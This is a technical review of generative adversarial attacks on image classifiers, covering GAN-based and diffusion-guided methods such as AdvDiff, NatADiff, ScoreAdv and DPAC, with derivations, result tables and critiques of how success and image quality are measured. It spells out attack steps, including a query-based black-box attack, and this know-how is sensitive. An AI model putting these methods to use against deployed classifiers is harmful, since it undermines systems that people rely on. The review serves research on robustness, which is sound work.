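*Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2023 and put online in 2026) used AT-GAN to train a defence. Its classifier recognises nine people by their walk, from the positions of 13 joints in three video frames recorded with laser scanners. Such recordings are expensive, so few exist, and AT-GAN can generate new ones, whereas a perturbation attack can only alter existing ones.

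Zalameda and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, which gave more weight to staying close to the original generator than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On a quality score from 1 to 9, the adversarial generator's skeletons averaged 4.10, the original generator's 4.35 and real ones 8.38. The attack stage lowered quality only slightly, but the original generator's skeletons already scored far below real ones. They don't report how often the generated skeletons fooled the classifier.

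Adding the adversarial skeletons to the training data made the classifier more resistant to five perturbation attacks. Attack success rates fell by 7 to 24 percentage points for a classifier that had been trained only on real recordings, and by 1 to 11 points for one that had also been trained on ordinary generated skeletons. The smaller gains in the second case suggest that some of the benefit comes from having more data, adversarial or not.

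Other researchers have built on AdvGAN and also start from a given picture. *AdvGAN++* (2019) feeds the generator features extracted from the picture by a network. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) tries to improve the balance between visual similarity and transfer to other classifiers. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) changes the picture over several passes, with a loss that keeps the final image close to the original. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a generator to compute a separate perturbation for each picture, much as Baluja and Fischer's adding networks did. Earlier attacks of its kind used one perturbation for all pictures.

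*VENOM* (2025) starts from random noise and a text prompt, but it uses a diffusion model and steers each image towards the wrong label while the model generates it.

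## How do diffusion models steer an image towards a mistake while generating it?

A diffusion model builds an image in many small steps, and at each step an attacker can adjust the unfinished image to make the target classifier more likely to get it wrong. The adjustment is based on the classifier's gradient, and researchers call this guidance. It does not change the diffusion model's parameters, so an attacker can use a model that someone else trained and can attack a new classifier without training anything.

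### Editing a picture or starting from noise

Some diffusion attacks edit a source image. DiffAttack converts the source into noise that the diffusion model would turn back into the same picture, then changes that noise while keeping the result close to the original. AdvDiffuser adds PGD-style changes during denoising, mainly in less noticeable regions. Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to keep PGD's results looking natural. In *DPAC*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish their method from AdvDiffuser and Diff-PGD because both need a source image. These attacks can alter textures and details, but the result still has to show much the same scene as the source.

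AdvDiff, NatADiff and DPAC start from random noise and a class label or text prompt, so no existing picture limits what they can draw. *ScoreAdv* can work either way. Without a reference image, it generates from noise alone. With one, it computes a map $m$ of the regions that most support the correct class, with values between 0 and 1, and mixes a noisy copy of the reference into the unfinished image $\tilde x_{t-1}$ at each step:

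$$x_{t-1} = (1 - m)\,\tilde x_{t-1} + m\,x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}.$$

Where $m$ is close to 1, the result copies the reference. In this mode, the main object comes largely from a photograph, so the method is closer to editing an image than to generating one from scratch.

### One guided step

Dhariwal and Nichol developed this kind of guidance to make a diffusion model generate images of a chosen class. They trained a classifier on noisy images and used its gradient at every step. An attacker instead uses the classifier under attack and steers the image towards a wrong class.

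1. Draw pure noise $x_T$, and choose a source class $y$ and a target class $y_{\text{target}}$.
2. Estimate the noise in the current image $x_t$. The network usually does this twice, with and without the source class, and the attack exaggerates the difference between the two estimates so that the picture shows the class clearly.
3. Use the noise estimate $\hat n$ to estimate what the finished image will look like.
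4. Pass this estimate to the attacked classifier, and compute the gradient of its log-confidence in the target class with respect to the noisy image.
5. Take one denoising step and add a multiple of the gradient.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains, then submit the image to the classifier.

The formula for step 3 follows from the way training images get their noise. A noisy image is $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,n$, where $x_0$ is the clean image, $n$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise grows. Replacing $n$ with the network's estimate and solving for the clean image gives

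$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\hat n}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Estimating the finished image is useful because most attacked classifiers have learned only from clean photographs, and Collins, French and colleagues (2025) do it for this reason in *NatADiff*. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) give the classifier the noisy image instead. They found that guidance then has little effect in the early steps, when the classifier can't yet recognise anything. *ScoreAdv* also uses the noisy image to attack classifiers, but it estimates the finished image to attack face recognition.

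### AdvDiff's two updates

AdvDiff first takes an ordinary denoising step for the source class, which gives $x_{t-1}$, and then moves the result:

$$x_{t-1}^* = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the random noise in that step, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. An ordinary step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. To favour the target class, Dai and colleagues multiply the Gaussian's density by the classifier's confidence in that class. One step covers only a small range, so they treat the log-confidence as linear within it, with gradient $g$. The product is then another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and mean $\mu + \sigma_t^2 g$, so they can sample from it by adding $\sigma_t^2 g$ to an ordinary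 draw.

The other update changes the starting noise. Once an image $x_0$ is complete, AdvDiff sets

$$x_T \leftarrow x_T + a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0} \log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x_0),$$

where $a$ is a second strength setting and $\bar\sigma_T$ is the noise level at the start. It then generates a new image from the changed noise, repeats this a set number of times and returns an image that received the target label.

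AdvDiff's way of changing the noise resembles Song and colleagues' latent search, but it doesn't pass the gradient through the generator. It only computes how each part of the finished image affects the classifier's output, then adds the result to the same position in the noise. This avoids tracing the gradient back through hundreds of denoising steps, but a change to the noise may not produce the same change in the finished image.

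The justification for the noise update is also weaker. Dai and colleagues again use a linear approximation, this time between the finished image and the starting noise. This kind of approximation is reliable only between nearby points, and a finished image is very different from the noise it came from. In their tests, more rounds of this update raised the success rate but lowered image quality. Each round is also another attempt, which may explain some of the increase in success.

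### What a push costs

A one-dimensional example shows why stronger guidance makes images less realistic. Suppose an image is a single number $x$, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the classifier's log-confidence in the target class rises by 2 for each unit of $x$. Multiplying the density by the confidence gives, up to a constant,

$$e^{-x^2/2} \cdot e^{2x} = e^{2} \cdot e^{-(x-2)^2/2},$$

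which is a Gaussian with the same spread, centred on 2. Ideal guidance thus shifts the whole distribution by 2.

For a shift of $m$, the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original is $m^2/2$, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The shift of 2 raises the average log-confidence by 4 and produces a divergence of 2 nats. Doubling the strength of the guidance doubles the shift to 4, which doubles the gain in log-confidence to 8 but quadruples the divergence to 8 nats. A real classifier's confidence can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise like this only over a limited range.

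If the classifier gives the target label whenever $x$ is above 2.33, 1% of ordinary draws get that label. A shift of 2 raises this to 37%. Reaching 99% takes a shift of 4.65, which gives a KL divergence of 10.8 nats from the ordinary distribution. Half of the results would then be above 4.65, a value that fewer than two ordinary draws in a million exceed. In a real image, such extremes are likely to appear as visible flaws.

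An attacker could also draw numbers without guidance and keep only those above 2.33. Every number kept would be a success, and the divergence from the original distribution would be $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats. No method with a 100% success rate can have a lower divergence, because successes are rare in the original distribution. But this takes 100 draws per success, and a million if the error occurs once in a million draws. Guidance is much faster, but it pushes many images further than necessary.

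Lee and colleagues derive the cost of a complete run. If $u_t$ is the push at time $t$, measured relative to the noise at that moment, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{guided} \,\|\, \text{unguided}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1 \|u_t\|^2\,dt.$$

A constant push of 2 in one dimension again gives a divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 2^2 = 2$ nats. The formula compares whole sequences of noisy images. The divergence between the finished images can be smaller but never larger.

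### AdvDiff's success and image quality

Dai and colleagues tested AdvDiff on ImageNet with a diffusion model that others had trained. Each image took 200 denoising steps, repeated for five rounds of the noise update. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the features that a recognition network computes for generated and real images. A lower FID means the generated images are more like real ones. They counted an attack as a success if ResNet-50 mislabeled the image, with no human check.

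| Method | Success rate | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model without an attack | – | 12.3 | – |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8% | 16.2 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 22.8 | 9.6 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 20.5 | 28.2 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Latent search with BigGAN | 96.8% | 25.4 | 11.2 |

Targeted AdvDiff has the highest success rate, the lowest FID and the shortest time of all these attacks. Its advantage over the latent search comes partly from a better generator, because the latent search uses BigGAN, which has an FID of 19.3 even without an attack. Dai and colleagues had to write their own version of AdvDiffuser, so its results may not be the best the method can achieve.

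The untargeted version pushes the image away from the source class instead of towards a target class. This lowers image quality, but the images transfer better to other classifiers. ResNet-152 mislabelled 52.0% of the untargeted images made to fool ResNet-50, compared with 20.5% of the targeted ones.

On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled LeNet with 94.2% of its images and a small ResNet with 92.1%, compared with 88.5% and 85.6% for the latent search. On ImageNet, raising the strength setting $s$ from 0.7 to 10 produced images with noisy textures, and raising the other strength setting, $a$, from 0.5 to 10 produced noisy images.

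### ScoreAdv's variation

*ScoreAdv* uses the same formula as AdvDiff to push each step. To update the noise, it adds noise to the finished image until almost nothing of the picture remains, then adds the gradient. The paper compares the two methods on ImageNet, using the gradient of one classifier at a time and testing the images on that classifier and nine others.

| Classifier that supplied the gradient | ScoreAdv, same classifier | AdvDiff, same classifier | ScoreAdv, other nine | AdvDiff, other nine |
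|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 92.1% | 51.2% | 49.7% |
| VGG19 | 100.0% | 94.7% | 50.9% | 43.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.4% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 44.4% |
| ViT-B | 88.7% | 90.1% | 57.3% | 50.3% |

ScoreAdv transfers better than AdvDiff on average, but with VGG19's gradient, about 70% of its lead comes from two of the nine classifiers, both of which use the MLP-Mixer design.

Its FID was 44.9, compared with 45.4 for AdvDiffuser and 48.6 for DiffAttack. The comparison, which leaves out AdvDiff, also measures how closely each result matches an original picture, so it apparently covers the mode that uses a reference image. The paper doesn't give a time per image, but its three rounds of 1,000 denoising steps add up to three times as many as in AdvDiff's ImageNet test.

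### When guidance only adds a small perturbation

Even when generation starts from noise, guidance may barely change the resulting image. Collins and colleagues compared images made from the same noise with and without ordinary guidance and found them almost identical. They suggest this happens because the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural pictures while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest region with the target label. For most classifiers, such a region lies a tiny perturbation away from almost any natural picture, so a very small change can be enough to reach the target label while keeping the image natural.

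Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiff's images have an average structural similarity of 0.96, on a scale where 1 means identical, and describe the perturbations as imperceptible. They present this as a strength, and such small changes do help keep the image in its source class. But they also mean that the attack explores little of the range of possible unrestricted adversarial examples. The latent searches had the same limitation, since they tend to end near their starting noise.

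NatADiff tries to make larger, visible changes. It builds on the observation that photographs which classifiers get wrong often contain something associated with the wrong class. A classifier that has learned to expect sharks in the sea, for instance, may fail to recognise a shark lying on sand. NatADiff therefore steers the image towards a mixture of the two classes. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from text prompts, and replaces the noise estimate with

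$$\hat n(x_t) + (1 - \mu)\,\omega\,v_{\text{source}} + \mu\rho\,v_{\text{both}} - s\,\beta_t\,g.$$

Here $\hat n(x_t)$ is the noise estimate without a prompt. $v_{\text{source}}$ is the change in that estimate when the prompt includes the source class, and $v_{\text{both}}$ is the change when it includes both classes, as in "banana and burger". The gradient $g$ has length 1, $\beta_t$ is the current noise level, and $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set the strengths. The weight $\mu$ sets how much the prompt with both classes contributes. Collins and colleagues start $\mu$ at 0.2. If an attempt fails, the algorithm can raise $\mu$ and $s$ and try again.

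NatADiff also changes how it computes $g$. It applies several transformations to the estimated finished image and averages the classifier's scores over the results. Cropping or rotating a picture tends to destroy a tiny perturbation, so the averaged gradient favours changes that survive. Collins and colleagues added the mixed prompt because this alone did not produce the natural-looking errors they wanted. At some stages, NatADiff adds noise back and denoises again so that the diffusion model can repair damage done by the guidance.

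The NatADiff paper compares its method with its own run of ordinary guidance on the same diffusion model, using 2,000 generated images per test. The target class was either random or the one whose name is closest in meaning to that of the source class. The table shows results with ResNet-50's gradient. All rates are shares of misclassified images, without a human check.

| Images | Mislabelled by ResNet-50 | Mislabelled by eight others, average | FID |
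|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, no attack | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 |
| Ordinary guidance, random target | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 |
| Ordinary guidance, similar target | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 |

With a similar target, NatADiff's images transfer far better than those from ordinary guidance, at almost the same FID. With a random target, the relative gain in transfer is about as large, but image quality drops considerably. A burger, for example, is harder to blend with an unrelated class than with another kind of food. The FID was worst, at 88.0, for a random target with the gradient of ViT-H, a large and accurate classifier. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that visible flaws in these images inflated the success rate.

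The FID column is only useful for comparing rows that start from the same kind of image. Real photographs get a higher (worse) FID than the images from ordinary guidance, probably because there were only 1,000 photographs and FID tends to be higher for smaller samples.

The comparison of transfer rates also lacks a baseline, because it has no row for unattacked Stable Diffusion images. With a random target, ordinary guidance fooled 31% to 34% of the other classifiers on average, whichever of three classifiers supplied the gradient. Such steady rates could arise if classifiers often mislabel Stable Diffusion's images even without an attack, for example because a class name has two meanings. NatADiff's lead over ordinary guidance is therefore better evidence than its absolute rates, though even that lead may include pictures that really show the target class, since the prompt includes that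 class.

NatADiff took about 103 seconds per image on a high-end consumer graphics card. AdvDiff took 9.2 seconds, but with a different diffusion model and setup, so the two times are only roughly comparable.

### Removing part of the gradient

DPAC tries to make guidance less damaging by removing one component of the gradient. Lee and colleagues use the direction $q = \nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, in which the noisy image becomes more typical of the diffusion model's output at step $t$. The model's noise estimate already supplies this direction. If $w$ is the classifier's gradient, DPAC computes

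$$u = w - \frac{w \cdot q}{q \cdot q}\,q,$$

which is at right angles to $q$. A small step along $u$ makes the image neither more nor less typical. DPAC scales $u$ to length 1 and multiplies it by a chosen strength $\eta$ before adding it to the image.

For example, take a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and an unfinished image at the point $(3, 0)$, where the direction $q$ points back to the centre. Suppose the classifier's gradient is $(2, 1)$. A step of length 1 along the full gradient leads to about $(3.89, 0.45)$, where the density is 24 times lower than at the starting point. DPAC removes the part of the gradient that points away from the centre and steps to $(3, 1)$, where the density is only 1.6 times lower. But the log-confidence in the target class rises by only 1 instead of 2.2, so DPAC needs more steps or longer ones to achieve the same increase.

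DPAC stands for "distribution-preserving adversarial control". As with AT-GAN, though, an attack that fully preserved the distribution would rarely fool the classifier. Lee and colleagues describe their formula as an approximation to one that would fully preserve the distribution, and the attack can work only because the approximation is imperfect. Steps that keep each image at the same density can still concentrate many images in a region where the classifier is wrong.

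The experiment used 1,300 generated images from 100 ImageNet classes to attack ResNet-50. The target for each image was the class after its own on ImageNet's list. Guidance was applied only in the last 20% of 200 steps. The baseline is the paper's own version of AdvDiff, which uses the full gradient. "Energy" measures the total size of the pushes. The paper doesn't report the time per image.

| Strength $\eta$ | Success, full gradient | Success, DPAC | FID, full gradient | FID, DPAC | Energy, full gradient | Energy, DPAC |
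|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 50.1% | 35.35 | 35.74 | 10 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 100.0% | 97.9% | 34.98 | 34.58 | 40 | 13.50 |
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 34.66 | 33.90 | 160 | 54.02 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 39.90 | 35.09 | 1,000 | 337.61 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 69.37 | 44.89 | 4,000 | 1,350.43 |

DPAC's advantage is clearest at strengths of 5 and 10, but an attacker wouldn't need to go that high, because the full gradient already succeeds every time at a strength of 1. When both methods succeed about 97% of the time, their FID scores differ by less than 1 point. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that 1,300 images is a small sample for measuring FID.

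The energy figures also cast doubt on the comparison. Lee and colleagues attribute DPAC's lower energy to the removed component, but a difference in schedule would explain it exactly. The last 20% of 200 steps is 40 steps. Forty pushes of length $\eta$ have a total squared length of $40\eta^2$, which matches every figure for the full gradient. Forty pushes that grow evenly from 0 to $\eta$ have a total of

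$$\eta^2 \sum_{k=0}^{39} \left(\frac{k}{39}\right)^2 \approx 13.504\,\eta^2,$$

which matches every DPAC figure to the last printed digit. This suggests that the baseline received full strength throughout the 40 steps, while DPAC's strength increased gradually.

If so, the weaker schedule could account for much of the difference in quality. At $\eta = 10$, DPAC has the same energy as the full gradient would have at a strength of about 5.8. Linear interpolation between the full gradient's FIDs at strengths 5 and 10 gives 44.7 at that strength, almost the same as DPAC's 44.89. The experiment would have to use the same schedule for both methods to show that removing the component helps.

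### Prompts and queries

An attacker can also change the text prompt, as in NatADiff and VENOM. *ScoreAdv* reports a test in which 97.5% of VENOM's images fooled ResNet-50 and 45.8% transferred to Inception-v3, compared with 97.6% and 46.7% for ScoreAdv. With ViT-B, the gap was much wider, at 17.2% for VENOM and 40.1% for ScoreAdv.

All the attacks so far need a gradient, either from the attacked classifier or from a substitute. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, replace it with queries to a classifier that returns its confidences. Their attack edits a source photograph. It adds enough noise that five denoising steps can recreate the picture, and then searches for a useful change before the first step and after each one. In its most effective form, the search estimates the gradient as

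$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{S(x + h\,r_i) - S(x)}{h}\,r_i,$$

where $S$ is the log-confidence in the most likely wrong class, each $r_i$ is a random direction and $h$ is a small number. If a random change raises the confidence, the estimate moves towards it, and if the change lowers the confidence, the estimate moves away. The attack then changes every number in the unfinished image by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in $\hat g$.

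Chen and colleagues also tried two ways of changing the prompt. One adds guidance towards whichever wrong class the classifier currently ranks highest. The other searches for a small change to the list of numbers that represents the original prompt inside the diffusion model. They attacked eleven ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 photographs. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy under attack, so lower means a stronger attack. For the attacks without queries, other classifiers supplied the gradient.

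| Attack | Queries per image | Remaining accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% | 66.1 |
| APA-GC, another diffusion attack | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Query search | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Query search | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Query search with wrong-class guidance | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |
| Query search with prompt search | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |

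The query search harms image quality much less than the transfer attacks do, and with 720 queries it fools the classifiers more often. It has the advantage of using the attacked classifier's outputs, which the transfer attacks do not use. Guidance towards the wrong class makes the attack stronger but raises the FID by almost 8 points. The prompt search barely affects quality, but for this estimator the extra queries are more effective when used on the image itself.

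Changing the prompt has little effect on its own. Without the query search on the image, ResNet-50's accuracy was 85.2% with wrong-class guidance and 67.9% with the prompt search. With the query search alone, its accuracy fell to 20.8%. So most of the effect comes from small changes aimed at the attacked classifier, not from features of another class that the diffusion model draws.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to intervene at every step. In one version, they used all 360 queries on the noisy starting image and ran the remaining denoising steps for each query. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only to 34.5%, compared with 21.8% when they spread the queries over the steps, and each image took 39.8 seconds instead of 6.4. The FID was slightly better (58.6 compared with 59.7) because the attack changed the image only once.

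They also adapted Na and colleagues' Latent-HSJA, which uses only the predicted label, to the same diffusion model. ResNet-50's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. More queries made the attack weaker because they brought each image closer to the original and to the decision boundary, so rounding the pixels to save the file often moved the image back across the boundary. At the $0.001 per query that Na and colleagues paid, 720 queries would cost $0.72, but the service would have to return confidences as well as a label.

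### The same attack in different papers

Success rates for these methods vary widely between papers. Three of the papers report results for images made with ResNet-50's gradient and tested on Inception-v3.

| Attack | Dai and colleagues | *ScoreAdv* | Collins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff or ordinary guidance | 14.9% targeted, 42.7% untargeted | 47.2% | 35.0% random target, 42.5% similar target |
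| DiffAttack | 43.9% | 42.1% | 47.1% |
| NatADiff | – | 18.7% | 60.1% random target, 68.3% similar target |

The figures for DiffAttack, which edits existing pictures and has publicly released code, agree fairly well. Attacks that generate images from noise depend more on the choice of diffusion model, guidance strength and target class, and their figures differ by a factor of three or more. Chen and colleagues found that eleven classifiers mislabelled 65.7% of NatADiff's images on average, which supports the higher figures for that attack. A method's lead over AdvDiff or NatADiff in one paper may therefore depend on the settings used for the older attack.

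## How do we know the image still shows what it is meant to show?

Most success rates for diffusion attacks include every image that the classifier labels as something other than the class the attacker asked the generator to draw. This includes images in which the generator drew the wrong thing.

### How many disagreements are the generator's fault

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images and 1% of them show the wrong class. The classifier mislabels 1% of the other 9,900, or 99 images. Its label also differs from the requested one on nearly all of the 100 wrong images, because it classifies them correctly. About 198 images then count as adversarial, and half of those are generator errors, although the generator gets only 1% of its images wrong.

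More generally, let $g$ be the share of images that show the wrong class and $c$ the classifier's error rate on the others. The generator's share of the disagreements is then about

$$\frac{g}{g + (1 - g)\,c}.$$

With $g$ at 1%, this share is 5% for a classifier that misclassifies a fifth of the good images, but 91% for one that misclassifies one in a thousand. An unchecked list of disagreements therefore becomes a less reliable guide to the attacked classifier's mistakes as the classifier gets more accurate.

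Before Dunn and colleagues trained their MNIST generator to attack, its own failures made up about a third of the disagreements.

A gradient search changes both rates, and it can favour the generator's failures. If Song and colleagues' search produces a 3 that the classifier labels an 8 with 60% confidence, the fooling term in its loss is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$. If it produces a clear 8, which the classifier labels correctly with 99% confidence, the term is 0.01. The search minimises the loss, so this term favours the failed attack, and only the other parts of the loss can prevent that outcome. Dai and colleagues call such results "flipped-label" images. They note that a success rate counts them as successes, along with pictures too distorted to show any class.

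### An argument from the number of dimensions

Song and colleagues attribute most disagreements that follow a small latent change to the classifier. They argue that the generator should be more stable because it maps few numbers to many, while the classifier maps many to few.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a random matrix $W$ that turns $m$ inputs into $n$ outputs. Its entries are independent and none is larger than $K$ in absolute size. If an attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the average change per output is at most

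$$\epsilon K \left( m + 4 \sqrt{\frac{m^2 \log 2 - m \log \delta}{n}} \right).$$

This bound rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs.

The proposition is true, but the square-root term is unnecessary. Each output is a sum of $m$ products, and a change to the inputs alters each product by at most $\epsilon K$. So no output can change by more than $\epsilon K m$, whether or not the entries are independent. This simpler bound is always lower than the one in the proposition, and it doesn't depend on the number of outputs. It is still lower for the generator, which has fewer inputs, but only if $K$ and $\epsilon$ are similar for both networks.

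Extra outputs do help in a narrower case, such as when every entry is independently $+K$ or $-K$ at random. With a single output, the attacker can match the sign of every entry and reach the full $\epsilon K m$. With far more outputs than inputs, no choice of input changes can match the signs for every output, and the average change is only about $0.8\,\epsilon K \sqrt{m}$. For 128 inputs, the change falls from $128\,\epsilon K$ to about $9\,\epsilon K$. This requires independence, because if every output had the same entries, one choice would match them all. A trained generator's outputs are not independent, since neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke change together.

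To apply the result to real networks, Song and colleagues replace each network with a linear approximation around a given input and assume, without proof, that its slopes are bounded and independent.

Even a proof that the pixels change little on average wouldn't show that the image keeps its class, because a few dark pixels can close the loops of a 3 and make it an 8. People also turn many pixels into one of a few labels, so an argument based only on dimensions would imply that their judgement is as unstable as the classifier's. The argument also assumes that the starting image is correct, so it doesn't cover noise vectors for which the generator fails from the start.

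Song and colleagues' crowd workers recognised far fewer of the 1s than of the other digits. The networks had the same dimensions for every digit, so something besides dimensions affects whether people recognise the image.

### Checking with a second classifier

An attacker can run each image through a second classifier and keep only the images it assigns to the requested class. An AC-GAN already includes an auxiliary classifier that could be used for this. But the generator was trained to produce images that this classifier assigns to the requested class, so some images that don't show that class will probably still pass.

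A separately trained classifier avoids this problem but may share the attacked classifier's weakness. Collins and colleagues cite the hypothesis that classifiers trained on different data learn the same misleading cues, because objects tend to appear in the same surroundings everywhere. When they chose target classes similar to the source, eight other classifiers mislabelled 64% of the images on average. Using one of those classifiers to check the images would typically mean discarding about two-thirds of them. That would be sensible if the discarded images showed the wrong class, but a serious mistake if they were the transferable attacks that Collins and colleagues wanted to make.

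If an independent classifier assigns an image to the requested class, the image probably shows that class. Failing this check is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the attack may have fooled this classifier too. An attacker who keeps only the images that pass discards every attack that transfers to this classifier, and so underestimates how well the method transfers.

### Checking with image-quality scores

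Papers on diffusion attacks often report FID. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary together, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The requested class appears nowhere in this formula. Shuffling the requested labels among the images would make most of them wrong and leave the score exactly the same. *ScoreAdv* presents its low FID as evidence that its images preserve the distribution of the reference images, which is a claim about the whole set and not about any image's label.

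Dai and colleagues try to detect flipped labels with two more scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of real images, and recall is the share of real images whose features lie close to those of generated ones. When the latent search steered BigGAN, precision fell from 0.95 to 0.81 and recall rose from 0.21 to 0.35. Dai and colleagues interpret the rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels, and some of their sample pictures do show the target class. With AdvDiff, recall rose only from 0.73 to 0.75.

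However, recall also rises if a generator draws a wider variety of correct images. Recall can stay the same while labels flip, if the overall mix of classes doesn't change. A rise is a good reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't show how many are wrong.

### Asking people

The only way to establish what people see in an image is to ask them, but their answers depend on the question. The next table compares three questions that researchers have used.

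| Question | A realistic image of the wrong class | An obviously altered image of the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Which class does this show? | fails | passes |
| Which of these two images is synthetic? | can pass | fails |
| Has someone modified this image? | can pass | fails |

Only the first question measures whether the image matches its label. The other two measure whether people would notice an attack, which matters if someone inspects the images before the classifier receives them.

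Whether an image passes also depends on the number of viewers and the rule for combining their answers. The table gives the probability that it passes under three rules, assuming each viewer independently has the same chance of seeing the requested class in it.

| Chance for each viewer | Majority of five | All of three | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 22% | 8% |
| 70% | 84% | 34% | 17% |
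| 90% | 99% | 73% | 59% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 94% | 90% |

A majority vote accepts many images that a sizeable minority of people would misread. Requiring unanimity removes most of these, but it also rejects clear images whenever a viewer misclicks. If each of five viewers misclicks 2% of the time, a unanimity rule rejects about a tenth of the clear images.

Viewers also need a way to reject an image, such as the "N/A" button that Song and colleagues gave their workers. Without it, someone who sees an unreadable scribble has to guess. If five people guessed among ten digits, three or more would pick the requested one less than 1% of the time. With two classes, such as male and female faces, three or more would pick the requested one half of the time, so the button matters most there.

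Votes can also split without a majority. Five workers with eleven options might give two votes to "3", two to "8" and one to "N/A". Song and colleagues use a majority vote but don't give a rule for this case. If the option with the most votes wins, an image could pass with only two votes out of five. Counting every vote without a majority as a failure would be stricter and easier to interpret.

ImageNet makes the first question much harder, because it has 1,000 classes and some differ only in details that most people don't know. NatADiff transfers best when the target class is similar to the true one, but Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can lead to confusions between closely related dog breeds. An ordinary viewer can confirm that such an image shows a dog but not that the classifier named the wrong breed, so this version of NatADiff is also the hardest to check.

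An image can also have two correct labels. If it contains both a burger and a banana, "banana" isn't clearly wrong. Collins and colleagues gave little weight to the prompt that mentions both classes, because larger weights sometimes made an object of the target class appear in the image. Fazlija and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of altered photographs by choosing originals with exactly one ImageNet object.

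### Human studies of diffusion-made images

Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people online in 2025. Of these, 150 rated images from three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA), with 50 people per attack. The other 196 rated images from three attacks that recolour photographs. All six attacks start from a real ImageNet photograph, and the attacked classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations.

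Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images on a scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Six more items tested whether they were paying attention.

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if they had statistical evidence that the average rating of its images was within 0.2 of the average for the real photographs. No attack met this standard. They required this evidence because a failure to find a difference could mean only that the study was too small.

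The table gives the average ratings and the Fréchet distance, which applies the same formula as FID to features from a newer network. The number of images for each attack follows from its success rate on 2,966 photographs. The last column gives the share of adversarial images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated as modified.

| Attack | Type | Rating, adversarial | Rating, real | Fréchet distance | Images | Flagged by GPT-4o |
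|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 | 241 | 29.5% |
| SemanticAdv | colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 | 421 | 89.1% |
| ACA | diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 | 1,270 | 61.4% |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 | 1,341 | 88.7% |
| cAdv | colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 | 914 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 | 2,735 | 94.7% |

AdvPP's images came closest to the real photographs but still scored 1.11 points lower. People in the AdvPP and ACA groups also rated the real photographs lower than other groups did, and they took about 23 minutes on average instead of 18 or 19. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a sign that the images were harder to tell apart.

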